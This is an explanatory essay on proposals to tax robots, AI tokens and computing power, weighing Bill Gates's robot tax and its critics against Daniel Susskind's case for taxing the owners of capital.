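Relying on Big Tech for revenue could make the government less willing to restrain it. Ten companies pay more than half of Ireland's corporation tax, so an Irish minister has to consider the budget before acting against one of them. A citizens' wealth fund with large holdings in the same firms would add to the problem, because a ruling that cut their profits would also cut the public's dividend. Susskind's case for an independent regulator is therefore stronger if his tax plans succeed.

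## The robot tax

A robot tax charges firms for machines or software that do work people used to do. It is narrower than a tax on profits, which takes the same share whether a company made its money with people or machines.

### Gates's proposal

In an interview with Delaney (2017), Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates gave the example of a factory worker who does $50,000 worth of work a year. The government collects income tax and social security contributions on her pay. Gates argued that if a robot takes over her job, the government should tax the robot "at a similar level". The money could pay for work that still needs people, such as caring for the elderly and teaching smaller classes. He also wanted the tax to slow automation somewhat, so that governments had time to find out which retraining programmes worked.

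Gates named no rate, but American payroll taxes alone, at 15.3 per cent, would come to $7,650 on that salary.

A European Parliament draft report had already raised the idea in May 2016, but in February 2017 members rejected a tax on robot owners to fund retraining for workers who lost their jobs, according to *Taxing robots?* (Shiller, 2017). Shiller, a Nobel-winning economist at Yale, thought a moderate tax, even a temporary one, might still be sensible.

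South Korea came closest to a robot tax that year. Companies there could claim a tax credit worth 3 to 7 per cent of their spending on automation equipment, and the government proposed cutting it by up to two percentage points. A firm that bought a $1 million machine would lose at most $20,000. Newspapers called this the world's first robot tax, though it only reduced a subsidy. The cut was easy to administer because officials already had to decide which equipment qualified for the credit.

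### Susskind's verdict

Susskind supported the aim of Gates's robot tax but had doubts about the tax itself. In Undark's *To Preserve Jobs for Humans, Some Propose a Robot Tax* (2020), published three months after his book, he said the idea needed a clearer definition of a robot. Computers already do part of most people's jobs, and it was unclear whether the government would tax those too. He also thought any tax on automation would have to avoid curbing its benefits. But he said the principle of taxing the owners of increasingly valuable capital "has to be right". He gave no rate or design that would meet his objections.

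Susskind's principle covers more than Gates's proposal. Suppose two firms each earn $10 million from the same software. One dismissed 100 people when it installed it, and the other is a start-up that never employed people to do that work. Gates wants to replace the tax that workers used to pay, so his argument applies most clearly to the first firm. Susskind cares about who receives the income, so he has equal reason to tax both.

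Undark also interviewed Xavier Oberson, a professor of tax law in Geneva, who sees a robot tax as a stopgap to pay for retraining. He wants governments to start designing one now, because it would need international agreement, which could take years. Dan Breznitz, who studies innovation at the University of Toronto, said a robot tax looked like "blaming the messenger". He and the Oxford economist Carl Frey would raise taxes on huge corporations instead, as Susskind would.

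### Why pick on robots?

Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, thought Gates was "seriously astray" and that his tax risked becoming "protectionism against progress", as Pringle (2026) recalls in *Bill Gates wants to tax robots to deter businesses from replacing humans*. In a 2017 column, Summers asked why Gates had singled out robots, when airport check-in kiosks, word processors and vaccines also reduce the need for some workers. He argued that governments should let the economy grow and share the gains, rather than impose taxes that shrink it.

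Susskind would agree with most of this. But Summers's advice works only if governments share out the gains. A machinist who loses her job in a country with a weak safety net may get nothing from a larger economy, and Gates's tax would at least have given her more time.

Varoufakis (2017), a former Greek finance minister, showed how hard the tax would be to calculate. In his example, Ken drives a harvester for a farmer called Luke, who is about to replace him with a robot called Nexus. Nexus has no salary, so officials would have to tax it as though it earned Ken's final salary. That figure would become more arbitrary every year, and a new farm that had never employed a driver would have no past salary to use.

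The government could instead tax Luke once, when he buys the robot. Varoufakis replied that manufacturers would then build the robot into other machinery. Officials could tax the price of Nexus if it were a separate device that sat in the driver's seat, but nobody could say how much of the price of a self-driving harvester was for the robot.

Varoufakis preferred a universal basic dividend. A fixed part of every new share issue would go into a public trust, which would pay all citizens an equal dividend from its income. If the trust held 10 per cent of a company that paid out $1 billion, it would receive $100 million, whether or not robots had earned the money. This is close to Susskind's citizens' wealth fund, except that the state would not have to buy the shares. But the trust would grow slowly, because it would get nothing from shares that companies had already issued. Varoufakis would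 also pay everyone unconditionally, which Susskind thinks would weaken solidarity.

### How high should the tax be?

Some economists have set aside the problem of definition and asked what the best rate would be. Costinot and Werning (2018), in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, assume that a government wants to reduce inequality but cannot target compensation at exactly the people robots have harmed. It can tax high incomes, but this discourages people from earning more. A robot tax narrows the gap in pay before income tax, so the government can rely less on income tax to reduce inequality.

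A small robot tax does little economic harm because it only stops purchases that were barely worth making, but a higher rate stops better ones. With American income taxes as they stood, MIT's *Should we tax robots?* put the best rate at between 1 and 3.7 per cent of a robot's value, or $1,000 to $3,700 on a $100,000 robot. Werning, who co-wrote the paper, said their analysis had all the ingredients for a big tax but did not produce one.

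Costinot and Werning also found that the best rate may fall as automation spreads and inequality grows, because the rate depends on how much additional robots would widen the gap in pay rather than on how wide it already is.

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles ask how long such a tax should last. In their model, robots replace workers in routine jobs and make other workers more productive. Older routine workers cannot change occupation, but young people can choose one that robots complement. *Automation and Taxation* (2021) summarises an early version of their work as finding that a robot tax protects the older workers' wages, which reduces inequality but also reduces efficiency somewhat. The best rate falls to zero as those workers retire. If the youngest is 40, the tax would end after about 25 years.

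A temporary tax suits frictional unemployment, because the next generation can train for jobs that exist. This reasoning does not apply to structural unemployment, in which young people would have no safe occupation to choose.

*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) gives a reason for a robot tax that might last. When a firm automates jobs, the workers it replaces have less to spend, and most of the lost demand falls on other firms. If ten firms share a market equally and each automated job destroys $20,000 of demand, the firm that automates bears only $2,000 of the loss. The best tax per job is the $18,000 that falls on the other nine. This tax shrinks as the replaced workers find new work, so it would stay high if they never did.

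This argument depends on the owners spending less of their gains on these firms' products than the workers would have spent. Carlsson-Szlezak's objection to Susskind applies here too, since owners have to spend their money on something.

All of these taxes would be unreliable ways to fund a basic income, for the same reason as Romer's advertising tax. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) shows that a rate high enough to stop automation raises nothing. Suppose firms install 800 machines when the tax is $5,000 per machine, but only 50 when it is $20,000. The lower tax raises $4 million and the higher one $1 million, so a government has to choose between protecting more jobs and raising more money.

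### Does America already favour machines?

The US tax system may favor machines over workers, the opposite of what a robot tax would do. In June 2025, on the Future of Life Institute's *Preparing for an AI Economy (with Daniel Susskind)*, Susskind said that in every year since 1981 the effective tax rate on hiring a worker had been higher than the rate on using a machine. He named no study, but his source was probably *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, 2020), whose calculations go back to the early 1980s.

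The paper puts the effective tax rate on labour at 25.5 to 33.5 per cent. The rate on software and equipment was about 20 per cent in 2000, 10 per cent in the 2010s and 5 per cent after the tax reforms of 2017. These figures support Susskind for this century and show a widening gap between the two rates. Brown, writing for MIT's business school, gives 5 per cent for all of the 2000s and 2010s, which is lower than the paper's figures for most of that time.

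A gap of this size can lead a firm to choose a machine over a worker even when the machine costs more before tax. Suppose a worker costs $40,000 a year before tax and a machine that does the same job costs $44,000. With a tax of 25 per cent on the worker and 5 per cent on the machine, the worker costs $50,000 and the machine $46,200, so the firm buys the machine. The firm saves $3,800, but the job uses $4,000 more in resources, and the government collects $2,200 instead of $10,000. If both rates were 15 per cent, the worker would cost $46,000 and the machine $50,600, and the firm would keep the worker.

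But equal rates would save few jobs if machines became much cheaper. In this example, the unequal taxes change the firm's decision only when the machine costs between $40,000 and about $47,600. The firm would choose a $10,000 machine under either system. The government would have to tax that machine at 400 per cent to make it as expensive as the worker at her current tax rate.

About half of the fall in the tax on machines since 2000 came from more generous rules on deducting their cost. Suppose a company pays 21 per cent tax on profits and buys a $100 machine that will bring in $110 next year and then wear out. If it can deduct the full price at once, it saves $21 in tax, so the machine costs it $79. It pays $23.10 in tax on the $110 and keeps $86.90, a return of 10 per cent, which is what it would have earned with no tax. If it also borrows the money and deducts the interest, the government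 may be subsidising the machine. Congress made full immediate deduction permanent in July 2025, a week after Susskind's podcast appeared.

The Tax Foundation, a Washington think tank, argues that the tax code does not favour automation, because firms can always deduct wages in full but cannot always do the same for equipment. This is right about the tax on company profits. But Acemoglu and colleagues also count payroll taxes and workers' income tax, which account for most of the gap between taxes on labour and capital. How much these taxes encourage automation depends on who bears them. If workers accept lower pay because of a payroll tax, hiring them costs the employer little more than it would without the tax.

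Acemoglu and colleagues would rather tax labour at about 18 per cent and capital at about 27 per cent than tax robots. They estimate that these rates would raise employment by 4 per cent. With those rates, the government could leave firms to choose between people and machines. This is good support for Susskind's view that it is better to tax the owners of capital than the robots.

But a state that has to pay for a basic income may be unable to cut taxes on labour. In that case, the three economists would instead add an automation tax of 12.9 per cent and cut the general tax on capital from 10 to 8.4 per cent, which is awkward for Susskind. The automation tax would apply only to tasks that people still do relatively well, where a machine displaces workers and saves little money. Self-checkout tills may be an example. Where machines are clearly better, the lower capital tax would encourage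 firms to use more of them.

Their model keeps government spending fixed, so it does not cover how to fund a much larger state. To apply it, officials would also have to know which tasks people still do relatively well, which is harder than defining a robot.

### Steering technology

On the same podcast, Susskind said politicians tend to think of technological progress as a train, which can go faster or slower but only along fixed rails. He prefers to compare it to a small sailing boat, because people can also choose its direction. Taxes are one way to influence that direction. If they stopped favouring machines, inventors might put more effort into tools that complement workers.

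Susskind thinks a robot tax has some merit but is no panacea. One problem is that nobody can reliably tell in advance whether a technology will replace workers. As he tells it, the number of bank tellers in America rose after cash machines arrived, though the machines had seemed certain to put them out of work. He credits the tellers' move into selling financial products and giving advice, as well as a growing economy. A government that had taxed cash machines to save tellers' jobs would have misjudged the machines' effect.

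A technology's effect can also change over time, as the satnav's would once cars drove themselves. A tax office that had correctly exempted satnavs because they helped drivers would have to notice when they no longer did.

These objections are strong against a tax that depends on sorting helpful machines from harmful ones, but much weaker against taxing people and machines at the same rate, because equalizing the rates requires no predictions.

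More fundamentally, Susskind doubts whether governments should protect work at all. People need an income and a sense of purpose, but many dislike their jobs, and the state could share out income in another way. Some writers would therefore welcome machines that replace workers. Gates disagrees. Pringle reports that when Gates renewed his proposal in August 2026, he wrote that his critics overlooked the value of work to people and society, and that a richer world could afford "a little inefficiency" to keep people employed. This may be reasonable while the inefficiency is small. Once machines are far cheaper than people, keeping people employed would cost much more, and the workers might prefer to have the money.

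### Taxing tokens and computing power

Gates now wants to tax AI tokens as well as robots. A token is a unit of text that a model processes, often a word or part of one, and AI companies commonly charge by the token. In *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) propose a surcharge at the point of sale and argue that it would be easier to audit than a robot tax. Others would tax computing power. The Nobel-winning economist Simon Johnson calls this "a sensible policy lever to consider" for slowing automation. The Cato Institute (2026) quotes his remark and disagrees with it.

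The robot tax has many variants. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists taxes on data centres, chips, data and robotaxis, among others. In Congress, the AI Tax and Work Protection Act would tax certain uses of AI, especially those that lead to job cuts, and a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would pay money from an AI fund directly to Americans, according to Thomson Reuters.

Both of the objections Susskind raised to taxing robots in 2020 also apply to taxes on tokens or computing. His April 2026 lecture proposed neither of these taxes.

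Tokens are almost as hard to define as robots. The economist Douglas Holtz-Eakin, a former director of the Congressional Budget Office, asked in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* how anyone could identify one token when software can divide and rearrange them in countless ways. A company could halve a flat tax per token, without doing any less work, by redesigning its model so that each token covered twice as much text. A flat tax would also be very uneven. One dollar per million tokens would add 5 per cent to the price of a model that costs $20 per million, and 200 per cent to the price of one that costs 50 cents. A tax set as a percentage of the price would solve both problems, but it would miss a company that ran a free model on its own computers and so bought no tokens.

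Computing power is easier to count, because it needs chips and data centres. A government could tax either the equipment or its use, as Albrecht notes in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*. But ITIF's *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026) warns that investment in computing would move abroad. A customer in Ohio can use a model that runs in Canada, so if the United States taxed its data centres, it might lose both the revenue and the construction jobs.

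Susskind's worry about curbing the benefits of automation applies to both taxes. A token tax falls on productive and wasteful uses alike, as the Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* points out. A hospital that uses AI to help its doctors would pay the same rate as a call centre that uses it to replace its staff. Gates wants exemptions for uses such as cheaper medicine and education, but officials would then again have to sort helpful uses from harmful ones. Korinek and Lockwood (Brookings, 2026) draw a more workable line between services that people consume and AI that businesses use to produce something else. A tax on personal chatbot subscriptions resembles an ordinary sales tax and does not discourage businesses from using AI to produce more.

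Taxes on tokens may also miss the people Susskind most wants to tax. If AI companies compete hard on price, they will pass the tax on to customers such as hospitals, and their shareholders won't bear it. A tax on economic rents is harder to pass on.

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, rejects Gates's taxes on robots and tokens but says he is "perfectly fine" with proposals to tax the ultra-wealthy more, according to Fortune (2026). Huang has an interest in cheap computing because his company sells the chips, but he is also one of the richest people in the world. The tax he says he would accept is much closer to what Susskind has in mind than the taxes he rejects.
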